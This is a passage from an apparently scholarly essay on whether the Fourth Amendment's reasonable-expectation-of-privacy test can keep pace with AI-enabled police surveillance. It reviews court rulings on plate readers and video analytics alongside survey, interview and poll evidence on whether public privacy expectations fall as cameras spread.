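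Even when a court rules that surveillance was a search, the defendant may still lose. Under the good-faith exception to the exclusionary rule, which the Supreme Court created in *United States v. Leon* (1984), courts admit unlawfully obtained evidence if the officers reasonably believed they were acting lawfully. The exception first covered reliance on a defective warrant, and the Court later extended it to reliance on a statute and, in 2011, to reliance on binding appellate decisions that a later ruling overturns. Timothy Carpenter won in the Supreme Court but stayed in prison because the FBI had obtained his records under a federal statute that seemed valid at the time.

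The good-faith exception also lets judges avoid the constitutional question, or makes the answer matter less. In *United States v. Moore-Bush* (2022), the full First Circuit considered a camera that had filmed a Massachusetts house from a utility pole for eight months. The judges split three to three on whether this was a search, so the court set no rule. All six agreed that the evidence could come in, including the three who thought it was a search, because the officers had relied on an earlier decision of the same court. As more appeals courts approve plate readers, more officers will have a binding decision to rely on, and defendants will have less to gain from showing that the network has grown beyond what that decision covered. Where no appeals court has ruled, prosecutors have a weaker claim to good faith, since trial judges' decisions do not bind other courts.

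A civil suit for an order to stop the surveillance avoids the good-faith exception, but the plaintiff must show an actual or imminent injury. Davis held that Schmidt and Arrington could challenge the photographing and storage of their cars, which happened daily, but not the lookups, because police had never looked them up and were unlikely to. Yet in *Carpenter* and the Baltimore case, the search had occurred when police gained access to the records. Norfolk argued that without a lookup there was no tracking. Davis did not have to decide that point, though he thought the city would "surely prevail" if it was right. An innocent driver can therefore sue over the cameras but not over the lookups, the step that judges find most objectionable. A suspect whose records were looked up can challenge that step, but the evidence may be admitted anyway under the good-faith exception.

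Courts could still require warrants eventually, and Kyle's case shows that a defendant can succeed. But the longer courts take, the more residents get used to the cameras. Davis described society's expectations as something that "evolves with time and technology". If the delay is long enough, judges might conclude that people expect to be watched this way before any network is dense enough to count as a dragnet.

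### When software does the looking

A plate reader logs one vehicle at a known spot, while video analytics can follow a pedestrian in a red jacket across thousands of cameras. Ferguson argues that this kind of tracking raises a different legal question from watching. The public-exposure rule in *Katz* and *Knotts* was made for onlookers, who see one street for a few seconds and forget most of it. If Ferguson is right that each identification is an active search through data, police need to justify the query even if the filming was lawful. The Baltimore majority took a similar view when it held that the search happened when police opened the stored images.

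In its brief in the Norfolk appeal, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026), a research and advocacy group, similarly asked the judges to evaluate plate readers by their "evolving capabilities and the inferences they enable".

Davis considered only the features in use in Norfolk and treated anything else Flock sells to other customers as irrelevant. The city's expert counted only full plate matches. Software that recognised a car by its roof rack when the plate was unreadable would add sightings without new cameras, and better route modelling would narrow the gaps between sightings. A city could therefore move much closer to tracking "the whole" of people's movements through a software update, which residents are less likely to notice than a new camera.

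The best reply to Ferguson begins with the point that not everything called a "search" in everyday speech requires a warrant. A detective leafing through a book of mugshots is searching in that sense and comparing a present image with stored ones, and nobody thinks this requires a warrant. If police may lawfully watch a recording, the argument goes, they may watch it with better tools. Scalia and Stevens disagreed about most of *Kyllo*, but both held that drawing an inference is not a search. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia likewise read *Carpenter* as allowing police to use technology for efficiency, and understood the Supreme Court's concern to be the logging of everybody's location. Ferguson's position would also have awkward results if applied to every match, because an alert that a stolen car, or a car carrying an abducted child, had just passed a camera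 would be a search.

This reply is convincing for a single match but much weaker when police use software to assemble a month-long record of someone's life. It depends on the labour saved being legally irrelevant, and the Supreme Court has not treated it that way. Alito's reason for protecting Jones was that following a car for weeks had been too difficult and costly to do routinely, and *Carpenter* adopted that reasoning. Before analytics, no police department could review a month of footage from thousands of cameras in full. Software makes that footage much like the phone records in *Carpenter*. A judge could accept that tagging one red jacket is not a search and still require a warrant to trace its wearer through four weeks of video.

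Courts then face Kerr's difficulty again, because they have to decide whether tracing someone for a day is permissible, or for an afternoon. In *Chatrie*, the court avoided drawing such a line for phones, partly because a phone might reveal what its owner does indoors at any moment. Street cameras do not reveal what people do indoors, so a judge would need another reason to protect someone from an afternoon of tracing.

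How well Ferguson's argument holds up as the software spreads would also depend on which comparison a judge chooses. Police analytics will look extraordinary next to a human onlooker however many departments use them, since people's eyes and memories do not improve. If the judge instead compares them with what shops and homeowners can do with their own cameras, the police advantage shrinks each time a manufacturer adds a feature, and prosecutors could cite *Tuggle*'s remark about general public use.

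## Do expectations fall when surveillance spreads?

In the Norfolk case, Judge Davis remarked that society's expectations evolve with time and technology. The second premise of the circularity argument is that people's expectations follow the practices they see around them. Both are claims about how people think, and researchers have gathered some evidence on them through repeated surveys, experiments and interviews with people who live with cameras and sensors.

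The question is hard to answer partly because "expect" can mean either to predict something or to think one is entitled to it. A driver who passes a plate reader every morning may predict that it will record the car, accept this because there is no other route to work, and still think the police should not keep the record. As cameras spread, people have to predict more recording to be accurate, but what they accept and what they think legitimate need not change. A study that measures only prediction, acceptance or perceived legitimacy may therefore be weak evidence about the other two.

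### A ruling that made phones more private

The best-known test, *The Myth of Fourth Amendment Circularity* (Kugler and Strahilevitz, 2017), examined whether Americans' expectations of privacy shifted after *Riley v. California* (2014) changed the law. (The case is unrelated to the helicopter case *Florida v. Riley*.) Police had arrested David Riley and taken pictures from his smartphone without a warrant. Courts had long let officers search whatever an arrested person was carrying, such as a wallet or briefcase, and federal appeals courts had often applied this rule to phones. The Supreme Court unanimously held that police generally need a warrant to search an arrested person's phone. Two of the three big television networks led their evening news with the ruling.

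The researchers surveyed separate national samples before the ruling, just after it, and one and two years later. Participants imagined someone under arrest and considered eight ways police might search the person's phone and eight physical searches, such as opening packages in the car. For each, they said whether the person would reasonably expect the police to do it and whether the Constitution allowed it without a warrant. The table shows the phone results, where higher scores mean more privacy, and the answers to a separate question about face recognition.

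| Survey | People | Privacy expected in a phone on arrest (1 to 5) | Phone searches thought to need a warrant | Face recognition at a sporting event violates expectations (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks before the ruling | 700 | 2.79 | 66% | 2.67 |
| One week after | 751 | 3.00 | 72% | 2.69 |
| One year after | 1,399 | 2.74 | 66% | 2.56 |
| Two years after | 1,294 | 2.78 | 65% | 2.47 |

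The rise after the ruling was small and appeared only among the 40 per cent who said they had heard of it. Their average was 3.19, compared with 2.88 for everyone else. A year later the gain had disappeared. Answers about physical searches and about tracking a car by GPS did not change significantly, although lawyers thought *Riley* had implications for long-term tracking.

At the end of the three later surveys, the researchers told participants what the Court had decided and asked the phone questions again. Among people who had not heard of the ruling, the average rose from 2.83 to 3.67, four times the increase that followed the ruling itself. Kugler and Strahilevitz had expected a result like this, because people who have just read a fact in a survey tend to repeat it in their answers. The gap is a reason to be cautious about any experiment that gives people information and measures their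 views minutes later.

These results are strong evidence against Posner's version of circularity, in which expectations follow the legal rule. Even before the ruling, participants thought police needed a warrant for two-thirds of the phone searches, although many courts had held otherwise.

But *Riley* raised privacy protection, and Kugler and Strahilevitz acknowledge that people might react differently to a ruling that lowered it. *Carpenter* and *Chatrie* did not test this, since both favoured privacy. A two-year study of one ruling also does not show whether expectations drift down as people live with a technology for decades, which Kugler and Strahilevitz call the weak version of circularity. They doubt it because the public never sees most of what police do and so cannot get used to it. The nearest American example they found of a government conditioning the public was compulsory baggage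 screening at airports, which began in 1973, when most Americans could not afford to fly regularly.

They also argue that slow drift would not harm their own proposal that courts use surveys to find out what people expect. If expectations take a generation to change, a survey still gives a judge a stable answer. That is a good defence of surveys, but it doesn't address the concern that people will expect less privacy after a generation of living with cameras.

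The face-recognition scores suggest such a decline. About 2,800 of the participants rated whether police would violate people's reasonable expectations of privacy by using face recognition at a public sporting event. The average score fell by 0.2 over two years, about as much as the phone score had risen after *Riley*, and had not recovered by the last survey. Scores also fell for remotely switching on a laptop's webcam and for getting emails from an internet provider. Scores for five other measures, including a camera in a public park, stayed roughly level, and none rose.

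Kugler and Strahilevitz set these declines aside because a ruling in favour of privacy could not explain them. The declines matter more than the phone figures for whether expectations fall as technology spreads. But they are weak evidence, because the changes were small and the last survey matched its sample to the population on more characteristics than the earlier ones had.

### The same questions thirty years apart

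Jacobi and Jaeger (2025), in *Katz's Imperfect Circle*, covered a much longer period. They also separated six ways in which the expectation test might become circular:

1. Judges mistake their own expectations for society's.
2. Judges' decisions change the expectations they claim to be finding.
3. A government lowers expectations by acting more intrusively.
4. A government takes advantage of groups that already expect less privacy.
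5. Court rulings discourage police from developing new techniques, so protection is too strong.
6. Court rulings keep police from using a technology that has since become common, so protection is too strong.

Scholars have mostly worried about the influence of judges, while judges have worried about manipulation by governments. The last item is the reverse of the worry that legal limits on AI cameras will weaken as the cameras become common. When a court protects people from a device while it is new, the precedent still binds the police after everyone owns one.

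To find out which of these happen, the two law professors repeated a survey that Christopher Slobogin and Joseph Schumacher had published in 1993. As Jacobi and Jaeger presented the work at a conference in January 2024, they recruited 118 American adults through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. Participants rated 20 police methods from 0 (not at all intrusive) to 100 (extremely intrusive). Fifteen of the methods came from the 1993 survey, and the law on them had not changed materially since. These are six of the fifteen:

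| Police method | 1993 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting the outside of a car in public | 20 | 36 |
| Following a pedestrian in a police car | 33 | 59 |
| Obtaining someone's voiceprint | 48 | 71 |
| Reading bank records | 72 | 86 |
| Watching someone's yard with binoculars | 69 | 67 |
| Questioning someone on a pavement for ten minutes | 70 | 46 |

The average intrusiveness rating across all fifteen methods rose from about 59 to 69. The ratings were not significantly related to the Supreme Court's decisions on the same methods. Nearly fifty years after the Court denied protection to bank records in *Miller*, for example, participants rated reading them as almost as intrusive as searching a bedroom. If rulings shaped expectations even slowly, the ratings should have moved closer to the ruling by then.

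Only the rating for questioning on the pavement fell significantly, and this appears to be the "one important exception" mentioned in the published article. Jacobi and Jaeger suggest that people may have absorbed *Terry v. Ohio* (1968), which lets officers briefly stop someone on reasonable suspicion, or may have become used to a police practice that attracted extraordinary media attention. *Terry* was already 25 years old at the time of the first survey, so police practice seems the more likely cause of a later fall.

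The exception makes the rest of the survey less reassuring. Police question people in the street but read bank records out of sight, and under the circularity argument, people should get used to practices they can see. Visibility can't be the whole explanation, though, because roadblocks and police cars tailing pedestrians are also visible, and their ratings rose by more than 20 points. Camera surveillance is only partly visible, since people can see the pole but not the search that an officer later runs on the footage.

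The sample is a weakness, and its size is only part of the problem. With 118 people and answers this varied, each average is accurate to within about five points, so the small sample does not explain a fall of 23 points. But it could hide a smaller decline. The drop in the face-recognition score that Kugler and Strahilevitz recorded would equal five points on a 100-point scale, about the smallest change a group this size can show. People who do paid tasks online may also differ from other Americans and from the people who answered in 1993. If the later group gave higher numbers to everything, much of the apparent rise in concern would disappear.

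Jacobi and Jaeger also found that people rated five newer technologies as more intrusive than the older methods, with averages of about 75 and 69. The difference is not large, and it depends on which examples are chosen. A hidden microphone on an office desk scored 89, but microphones are not new. Officers' use of smart glasses to identify people by face recognition scored 61, below the average for the older methods.

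If people do judge new surveillance tools more harshly, they may object because the tools reveal more, in which case the objection should last. Or they may object because the tools are unfamiliar, in which case the objection will fade as the tools spread, as the circularity argument predicts. One survey of new technologies cannot separate these explanations. Researchers would need to ask the same questions again in ten or twenty years.

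### What people think everyone else thinks

In a second study, the same 118 people read eight scenarios in which police got information stored by a novel technology. Each scenario came with a statement that 23, 51, 74 or 89 per cent of society believed people had a reasonable expectation of privacy in it. Participants then rated their own view from 0 (clearly no expectation of privacy) to 100 (a clear expectation). They gave significantly higher ratings when the stated share was a majority than when it was 23 per cent, but the size of the majority made no significant difference.

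A larger experiment supports the general finding. In *Data Privacy and Pluralistic Ignorance*, Rader (2023) tested 746 people on their choices about devices that can infer things they might not want to disclose. Participants' beliefs about what others did and thought influenced whether they would use the devices. Psychologists call it "pluralistic ignorance" when most people privately hold one view and wrongly think that most others hold another.

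This lets the circularity argument work without relying on courts or governments. A person who sees a camera on every porch may conclude that the neighbours don't mind being recorded, and start to mind less. The neighbours may draw the same conclusion from that person's camera. Kozinski and Nguyen's point about conspicuous exhibitionists would then apply to the public as well as to judges.

Both experiments measured reactions to information that people had just received, so the caution about Kugler and Strahilevitz's participants applies here too. Someone who reads that 89 per cent of society expects privacy may repeat that answer to the next question without any lasting change of mind. But people on a street full of cameras see evidence of surveillance every day, whereas survey participants receive information only once. In *Privacy and human behavior in the age of information*, Acquisti,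 Brandimarte and Loewenstein reviewed a wide range of research and concluded that companies and governments can manipulate how much people worry about privacy. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that expectations are naturally stable, though both could be true if court rulings have a weak influence and daily experience has a strong one.

### Living under cameras

Britain's experience with closed-circuit television (CCTV) is close to a field test of this question. From about 1999, a government program paid for hundreds of CCTV systems in town centres, car parks and housing estates. Gill and Spriggs surveyed people in 12 areas for the Home Office, the interior ministry, before the cameras arrived and again about 14 to 20 months later (*Assessing the impact of CCTV*, 2005).

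Before the cameras were installed, 17 per cent of respondents were concerned about civil liberties, and afterwards the share fell by two to seven percentage points in all but two areas. Support for the cameras also fell. The proportion who were happy or very happy to have them declined in nine of the 12 areas, including one where it dropped from 89 to 69 per cent, but it remained high nearly everywhere.

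Disappointment with the cameras explains the drop in support better than worry about privacy does, since that worry also fell. *Public Perceptions of CCTV in Residential Areas* (Gill, Bryan and Allen 2007) reports that residents had supported the cameras because they believed the cameras would deter crime. Gill and Spriggs found that the share who thought crime had fallen after installation was 12 to 55 percentage points below the share who had expected it to fall. A judge could conclude that residents had adapted to surveillance or were turning against it, depending on whether the judge looked only at worry about privacy or only at support.

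The effect on privacy was modest, and the cameras were limited. Operators in a control room watched the screens, though not all the time. The cameras did not identify people or build a searchable history of their movements, so getting used to being filmed in 2003 did not make people used to being identified.

In a much smaller study of far heavier surveillance, researchers in Helsinki spent a year monitoring ten volunteer households with video cameras and microphones and logging their use of computers, phones and televisions (*Study exposes the negative effects of increasing computerized surveillance*, 2012). All but one of the twelve participants reported annoyance, concern, anxiety or anger. One household left after six months, describing the loss of privacy as unbearable.

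For the others, privacy concerns levelled off after about three months. The researchers attributed this to changes in behaviour, although it looks like habituation. Almost everyone had found ways to control what the system detected, by hiding activities from the sensors or doing them outside the home. The new routines were fragile, and an unplanned social event could disrupt them.

The participants knew they would be watched and had agreed to it, yet they went to some trouble to avoid it. So their levelling-off cannot show that they thought being watched in the bathroom or the bedroom was acceptable. If anything, the sample should overstate how common acceptance is, because everyone in it had volunteered by answering an advertisement.

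*Mind the Gap* (2026), a study of glasses with built-in cameras, found that people who knew the devices better were less concerned about privacy. Concern fell sharply with familiarity among wearers but gradually among bystanders. The study compared people at one time, so unconcerned people may simply be more likely to learn about such glasses. If familiarity does reduce concern, though, owners of doorbell cameras would get used to them faster than the people they record. Owners are also the people whose purchases a court would count in deciding whether a device was in general public use.

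### Giving up without agreeing

Researchers use the term "digital resignation" for wanting control over what companies know about oneself but feeling unable to get it. Resigned people can look indifferent to an observer because, like people who don't care, they don't change any settings.

The most detailed evidence comes from China, where Meng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Neglect to Resignation*, interviewed 31 smartphone users in 2014 and followed up in 2017, 2020 and 2023. Of the 25 who completed all four rounds, 20 passed through the same three stages.

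In 2014, most of the 20 participants thought it natural for an app to use their contacts, photographs or location, since it needed them to work. Between then and 2020, they became wary as advertisements followed them from one app to another and new indicator lights showed when a microphone was on. Around two-thirds tightened their phone settings, and 13 tried to confuse the recommendation software by browsing at random or deleting their history. By 2023, they had mostly given up these efforts.

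Many participants stopped resisting because, although they could refuse an app access to a camera, they could not tell what an AI system would infer from all the other data it had. One participant called access to photographs and audio reasonable in 2014 and was switching permissions off in 2020. In 2023 the same participant said, "I basically do nothing, because it cannot be solved at all."

The pattern was common, but the other five participants did not follow it. Three kept protecting themselves, which caused them considerable stress, and one of these had suffered identity theft. Another never cared about privacy, and the fifth, who had technical training, thought from the beginning that the problem had no solution. Age, sex and education made no clear difference to who ended up resigned, although better-educated participants tended to become wary earlier.

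In 2014 these 20 people predicted little surveillance and did not object to what they knew of. In 2023 they predicted a great deal and objected to it, but had stopped acting on their objections. This is close to the resignation that Alito foresaw in *Jones*.

The expectation test works badly for people who expect to be watched but still object to it. A judge who asks what such a person predicts will find no expectation of privacy. Harlan's requirement that a person "have exhibited" an expectation makes this worse, because someone who has given up on privacy settings exhibits nothing. Only a judge who asks what the person thinks is legitimate will learn of the objection. Tokson's forecast that protection will shrink as people learn more is accurate if judges ask what people predict, but wrong if they ask what people think is legitimate.

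It is unclear how well the Chinese findings apply to policing or to other countries. The study concerned companies' use of data, and the researchers recruited some participants through their own social networks. Meng and colleagues also note that a few "super-apps" in China combine messaging, payment, transport and identity services, which makes it unusually hard to opt out. Americans can change apps more easily. But a driver who wants to avoid plate readers has fewer options than a phone user in either country, so drivers may become resigned sooner.

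*A Longitudinal Study of Social Media Privacy Behavior* (2011) surveyed users between April 2009 and March 2011, while social media was still spreading quickly. Their concern about privacy and their distrust of the sites increased significantly, and they disclosed less. This suggests that expectations can rise as a technology spreads. The Chinese interviews suggest that the effect changes over time, with people growing more concerned as they discover what a system does, then largely giving up on protecting their privacy once they decide they can't stop it.

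Few studies run long enough to cover both phases. *A Systematic Review of Ethical Concerns with Voice Assistants* (2022), which covers speakers and phones that respond to spoken commands, found little data on how people's use changes beyond days or months, and called for researchers to repeat earlier studies. Courts will probably have decided many cases about AI cameras before long-term studies of them exist.

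### Polls on police face recognition

Repeated polls could show whether whole populations adapt. Several British polls on police face recognition appear to show a large rise in approval. According to the British government's *Public attitudes to police use of facial recognition technology*, about 70 per cent of people in 2019 supported its use in criminal investigations, and 91 per cent in a recent survey thought it beneficial for policing.

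However, the two questions differ, and wording can affect poll results more than the passage of time. A person can think a tool is useful to the police and still oppose it. The Nuffield Foundation's *British public want restrictions on the use of facial recognition technology* reports that in the Ada Lovelace Institute's earlier polling, only 49 per cent supported face recognition in day-to-day policing, even with safeguards. That is about 20 points below support for its use in criminal investigations, a gap as large as the supposed rise over the following years. People in the same poll also said they feared that surveillance would become normal.

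Later polling by the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, found both approval and unease. *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* reports that 39 per cent of the public were concerned about police face recognition, although nearly everyone thought it was useful. *Survey shows concerns in public attitudes towards AI* (Say, 2025) reports that 90 per cent had heard of it. The same survey of 3,513 people found that 72 per cent wanted AI regulated, up from 62 per cent in 2022, so demand for rules rose over three years of rapid adoption. The question was about AI in general, but it is one of the few that researchers have asked more than once.

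Familiarity seems to make people more comfortable. In research for the ICO, Britain's data-protection regulator, participants were most at ease with biometric checks they already used, such as those for unlocking a phone or passing through an airport. But someone who unlocks a phone has chosen to be recognised and gets something in return, so their comfort with it does not imply consent to being recognised by a police camera on the way home.

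National averages also hide differences between groups, which matter for the fourth item on Jacobi and Jaeger's list, a government taking advantage of groups with lower expectations. In the 2025 survey, 57 per cent of Black people and 52 per cent of Asian people were concerned about police face recognition, compared with 39 per cent of the public as a whole. People who live where police use the cameras most will be the quickest to predict that a camera will identify them. If courts measured expectations by what people predict, those residents would have the weakest claim to protection, however strongly they objected.

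## What people expect of cameras that identify and infer

In *Smith v. Maryland*, Justice Blackmun doubted that callers expected privacy in the numbers they dialled. Since the early 1990s, a small group of researchers has tested claims like that by asking people about many police methods. Most of their results suggest that the public expects more privacy than judges suppose. Answers about cameras are more mixed, because they vary with the camera's purpose, who runs it and how the researcher words the question.

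### Ranking police methods by intrusiveness

In a 1993 survey that Jacobi and Jaeger later repeated, Christopher Slobogin and Joseph Schumacher described police methods to 217 people and asked how intrusive each one was. Scott-Hayward, Fradella and Eastwood (2025), in *The Role of Empirical Scholarship in Fourth Amendment Privacy Jurisprudence*, quote a federal court in Ohio that noted participants had rated reading bank records as more intrusive than a pat-down or even a 48-hour arrest. Under *Miller*, police need no warrant to read bank records, but they need reasonable suspicion for a pat-down and probable cause for an arrest. The law was therefore stricter about the methods that these participants found less intrusive.

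The questionnaire's use of the word "intrusive" may explain some of that, since it suggests prying more than force. Someone who has spent two nights in a cell would probably not rank the experience below a stranger looking at their bank statement. The survey is therefore a better guide to how people compare ways of gathering information than to how they compare those methods with arrest.

Ranking does help with one common doubt, that people in surveys simply object to whatever the police do. Professors who conduct these surveys filed a brief in *Carpenter* under the name Empirical Fourth Amendment Scholars (2017). They pointed out that participants regard roadblocks and the collection of airline passenger lists as fairly mild. Participants see roadblocks this way even though stopping a car at one is a seizure under the Fourth Amendment.

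### Does the length of tracking matter?

Strahilevitz and Kugler (2016), in *Actual Expectations of Privacy, Fourth Amendment Doctrine, and the Mosaic Theory*, tested whether the public shares the aggregation theory's concern with long tracking. They asked a nationally representative sample of 739 people about police using a car's built-in GPS to locate it, or to track it for a day, a week or a month. Depending on the duration, between 54 and 63 per cent said this would violate people's reasonable expectations of privacy, and between 19 and 27 per cent said it would not. Most people objected even to the shortest tracking, and the duration made little difference to their answers.

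Judges have distinguished much more sharply than survey respondents between a single journey and a month of tracking. The survey answers fit better with a rule that every plate lookup is a search, or with the ruling in *Chatrie*, where two hours of data were enough to count as a search.

GPS tracking is an imperfect comparison for plate readers, because a GPS unit transmits from inside a person's own car, while a plate reader photographs what anyone on the pavement can see. In the same survey, people considered cameras in parks and face recognition at sporting events fairly unintrusive. A court that followed public opinion would therefore have protected drivers from GPS tracking of any length, but might have let police identify everyone in a stadium.

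Strahilevitz and Kugler asked whether police would violate reasonable expectations by getting stored records from a phone company to see whether someone's phone was near a particular place on a particular day. Of those who answered, 49 per cent said this would be a violation, 31 per cent said it would not and 20 per cent were neutral. Objectors outnumbered those who saw no violation, but they were not a majority. A judge would have to decide whether a plurality is enough, and Harlan's phrase about what "society" is prepared to recognise does not settle this.

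### Innocent people and suspects

In 2018, Bernard Chao, Catherine Durso, Ian Farrell and Christopher Robertson published a larger survey. They put 18 scenarios to 1,200 people and adjusted the results to resemble the national population more closely. The highest share, 91 per cent, said police would violate their expectations by attaching a GPS tracker to their own car for 28 days. The share was about the same for a search of a suspect's bedroom and lower for the use of an infrared camera on a house, which the Supreme Court had held in *Kyllo* requires a warrant.

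Eighty-five per cent of participants objected when the scenario involved seven months of their own location data from a phone company and gave no hint of a crime. In another version, the data belonged to someone else and the police had found evidence of criminal activity. This change in wording lowered the share who objected to about 60 per cent.

Two things changed at once, so it is hard to tell which one mattered. Strahilevitz and Kugler had asked some participants about "your" expectation and others about "people's", changing nothing else, and privacy scores were somewhat higher with "your". They also compared "privacy", "expectations of privacy" and "reasonable expectations of privacy", and found no significant difference. The news that the police had found something probably accounts for part of the 25 points.

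This is awkward for courts because judges nearly always see the less sympathetic version, since defendants ask to exclude evidence only when the police have found some. The brief argues that participants should imagine an innocent target, because the Fourth Amendment arguably requires it. The majority in *Chatrie* reasoned similarly when it held that whether officers have made a search cannot depend on what they find.

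Opinion also differed between groups. Chao and colleagues found that non-white participants had higher expectations of privacy in their location data than white participants, and in the earlier survey, acceptance of the third-party doctrine varied with age. According to the brief, Americans in general are younger, poorer, more rural and less educated than their judges.

### Imaginary cameras in real places

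None of these surveys covered most of what video analytics can do. *Did you know this camera tracks your mood?* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2021) is the most detailed study of these capabilities. It used experience sampling, in which people answer questions during their ordinary day. Between May and November 2019, 123 people in Pittsburgh each carried a phone app for ten days. When they visited a place such as a shop, clinic or gym, the app described a camera system that could plausibly be running there, such as one that read shoppers' faces to judge their reactions to the merchandise.

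Participants first answered two questions to show that they had read the details. They then reported how surprised and how comfortable they were, whether they would want to be told about the system, and whether they would allow it if given the choice. Each evening they explained their answers. The researchers varied the purpose, whether the software identified people, how long the operator kept the footage and results, and whether the operator shared them. Participants responded to 2,328 scenarios, about 19 each, and were somewhat or very uncomfortable with 59 per cent of them.

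Purpose mattered most. The comparison was with an ordinary security camera without analytics, which close to 70 per cent of participants would have allowed.

| What the software does | Odds of refusing it, compared with an ordinary camera |
|---|---|
| Counts people anonymously | No significant difference |
| Detects petty crime without identifying anyone | No significant difference |
| Recognises faces in place of ID cards | 5.5 times as high |
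| Chooses advertisements for people | At least 6 times as high |
| Predicts employees' productivity | 23.5 times as high |
| Predicts people's health | 29 times as high |

Odds ratios make changes look larger than they are. For predicting productivity, the share of people who would allow the system fell from close to 70 per cent to just over 20 per cent.

Identification mattered in some settings. Software that recognised known criminals was less acceptable than a plain camera, but software that spotted petty crime without naming anyone was not. In advertising, identification hardly mattered. Participants were more likely to refuse advertisements based on characteristics such as race or age, which three of the ten interviewees described as profiling, than advertisements aimed at them individually. Anonymity did not make the software acceptable if people disliked the conclusions it drew.

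Public opinion and case law are furthest apart on inference. Under *Kyllo* an inference is not a search, but participants in the Pittsburgh study most often refused systems that drew inferences about their health and work. However, the scenarios concerned employers, insurers and shops, and participants may have feared an employer's power more than the inference itself. The scenarios also did not include police inferring someone's mood or religion from street footage.

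How long an operator kept the footage or the results had no significant effect on whether people would allow the system. Some participants at first confused the two retention periods, so the finding may partly reflect how hard the details were to follow. Even so, it fits poorly with legal rules on plate readers, which give a lot of weight to whether the police keep the data for 21 days or 30.

The researchers could predict much about a group's response from a system's purpose, but people in similar places with similar scenarios still disagreed. The team used the data to train software that predicts whether an individual will allow or refuse a system, so that a phone app could suggest privacy settings. That approach suits an app, which can treat each user differently, but a court has to set one rule for everyone on the street.

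Zhang and colleagues also measured surprise and refusal separately, which few legal surveys do. The two were only moderately correlated (0.35, where 1 is a perfect correlation). Over the ten days, participants became less surprised by the scenarios but slightly more likely to refuse them. One participant reported having "become desensitized to the practice", while others said that repeatedly thinking about the cameras had made them more negative. A judge who relied on surprise would have seen expectations of privacy fall over those ten days, even though participants were becoming less willing to permit the cameras.

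Ten days is short, and the app reminded people of the cameras in a way that real cameras do not. The participants were mostly young, and 72 per cent had a university degree. The researchers do not claim that this sample represents the general population.

### What recent polls add

Larger polls use better samples but ask vaguer questions. In June 2019, the Pew Research Center asked 4,272 American adults about face recognition. Security Magazine's *More Than Half of U.S. Adults Trust Law Enforcement* reports that 59 per cent thought it acceptable for police to use the technology to assess security threats in public spaces. Only 36 per cent trusted technology companies to use it responsibly, and 18 per cent trusted advertisers. Trust in the police was much higher among older generations, to which most judges belong. Next TV reports that 76 per cent of people aged 65 and over in the same poll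 trusted police with the technology, compared with 42 per cent of those under 30.

In a separate Pew Research Center survey, a majority said people should assume they are being monitored in public. The result shows only what people predict, though a prosecutor could quote it as proof that nobody expects privacy on the street.

Many people have no settled opinion. Verasight's *Most Americans don't know what their state spends on facial recognition* (2025) describes an April 2025 survey that asked 1,000 adults how they rated their state government's spending on facial recognition. Of these, 52 per cent said they were not familiar with it, 20 per cent thought the level about right, 18 per cent too high and 11 per cent too low. If the survey had offered only the last three answers, it would have recorded opinions that half the sample did not hold.

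Polls on license plate readers in 2026 gave seemingly contradictory results because they asked different questions. Hanwha Vision America, which sells cameras, surveyed 1,000 adults and found that 77.9 per cent supported plate readers. 98.3 FM The Word's *Public aid or public worry?* explains that nearly half of those supporters wanted strict rules and oversight as a condition, so only about two in five adults supported the readers unconditionally. CivicScience, a polling company, asked about specific policies. Among people with an opinion, 52 per cent wanted police to enter a case number for every search, 43 per cent wanted to cancel the contracts, and 43 per cent wanted to cut the time police may keep the data from 30 days to seven.

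The National Policing Institute's *What the Public Thinks About License Plate Readers*, based on a survey of 1,435 adults, highlights opposition to the readers. That opposition depended on what police used them for and what rules governed them, and did not divide neatly along political lines. This resembles the Pittsburgh result, where purpose mattered most.

Framing can produce very different impressions even within one survey. The Harris Poll questioned 2,089 adults for LiveView Technologies, a company that sells security camera systems. TechBuzz News (2026) reports that 94 per cent would expect nearby cameras to help solve the case if they were the victim of a crime in a public place. Security Sales & Integration's *Three-Quarters of Americans Want 'On/Off' Switch for AI Surveillance* (2026) took its headline from the same survey. These findings are compatible because a crime victim can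 want the footage and still want a way to turn the software off. But "expect" in the first question refers to a service that people hope for after a crime, and the answers do not show that they expect police to follow them on an ordinary day. A lawyer who quoted only the 94 per cent could make it sound as if they did.

### Should judges rely on surveys?

Courts have mostly ignored this research. Scott-Hayward and colleagues identified 13 articles, published up to the end of 2023, that measured expectations of privacy for Fourth Amendment purposes. Scholars had cited these articles hundreds of times, but lawyers had cited them only 33 times in briefs and judges only 13 times in opinions. Several of those judges cited them only to define the mosaic theory, as Judge Flaum did in *Tuggle*. In *Carpenter*, the majority cited none of the surveys that professors had submitted, and only two dissenters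 mentioned such work.

Just one ruling used a survey to support its result. In *Love v. State* (2016), the highest criminal court in Texas overturned a capital conviction because the state had obtained the defendant's text messages without a warrant. Along with case law, the court cited a survey in which over 90 per cent of respondents thought police should need at least something like probable cause to read such messages, or should never have access to them. The judges described their source only as "a recent survey". The survey's participants were paid online workers. Black people were under-represented, and the share who were Hispanic was about half the national figure.

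The basic argument for surveys is that the expectation test already depends on a factual question, and judges who do not consult the public rely on their own experience. Jacobi and Jaeger consider this a bigger problem with the test than circularity, and want judges to use scientific research instead. The professors' brief in *Carpenter* adds that courts routinely accept surveys in trademark disputes, where the issue is what consumers believe. It proposes that when several well-designed studies find that most Americans expect privacy in some setting, judges should presume that the expectation is reasonable. The professors think this would make the law clearer and more predictable.

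The objection about samples is the easiest to answer. Kerr criticised the early studies for relying on small groups or students, and later researchers have used national samples or adjusted their figures. Four studies with different flaws all found that more people expected privacy in phone-location records than did not. The Texas survey had too few minority participants, so it may have understated the demand for privacy, if minorities feel about text messages as Chao's minority participants felt about location. But agreement across studies takes years to develop. No comparable body of research covers police use of video analytics, and the software could change several times before one exists.

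Justice Neil Gorsuch raised a more basic objection in his *Carpenter* dissent. If the test is about what people actually expect, he wrote, it is unclear why judges should apply it, because legislators answer to voters and are better able to find out what they want. He cited Slobogin and Schumacher as evidence that judges gauge expectations badly. He also observed that people tolerate more intrusion when the crime is more serious, whereas the Supreme Court maintains that the seriousness of the offence does not reduce Fourth Amendment protection. He doubted that his colleagues would change their rulings to match public opinion.

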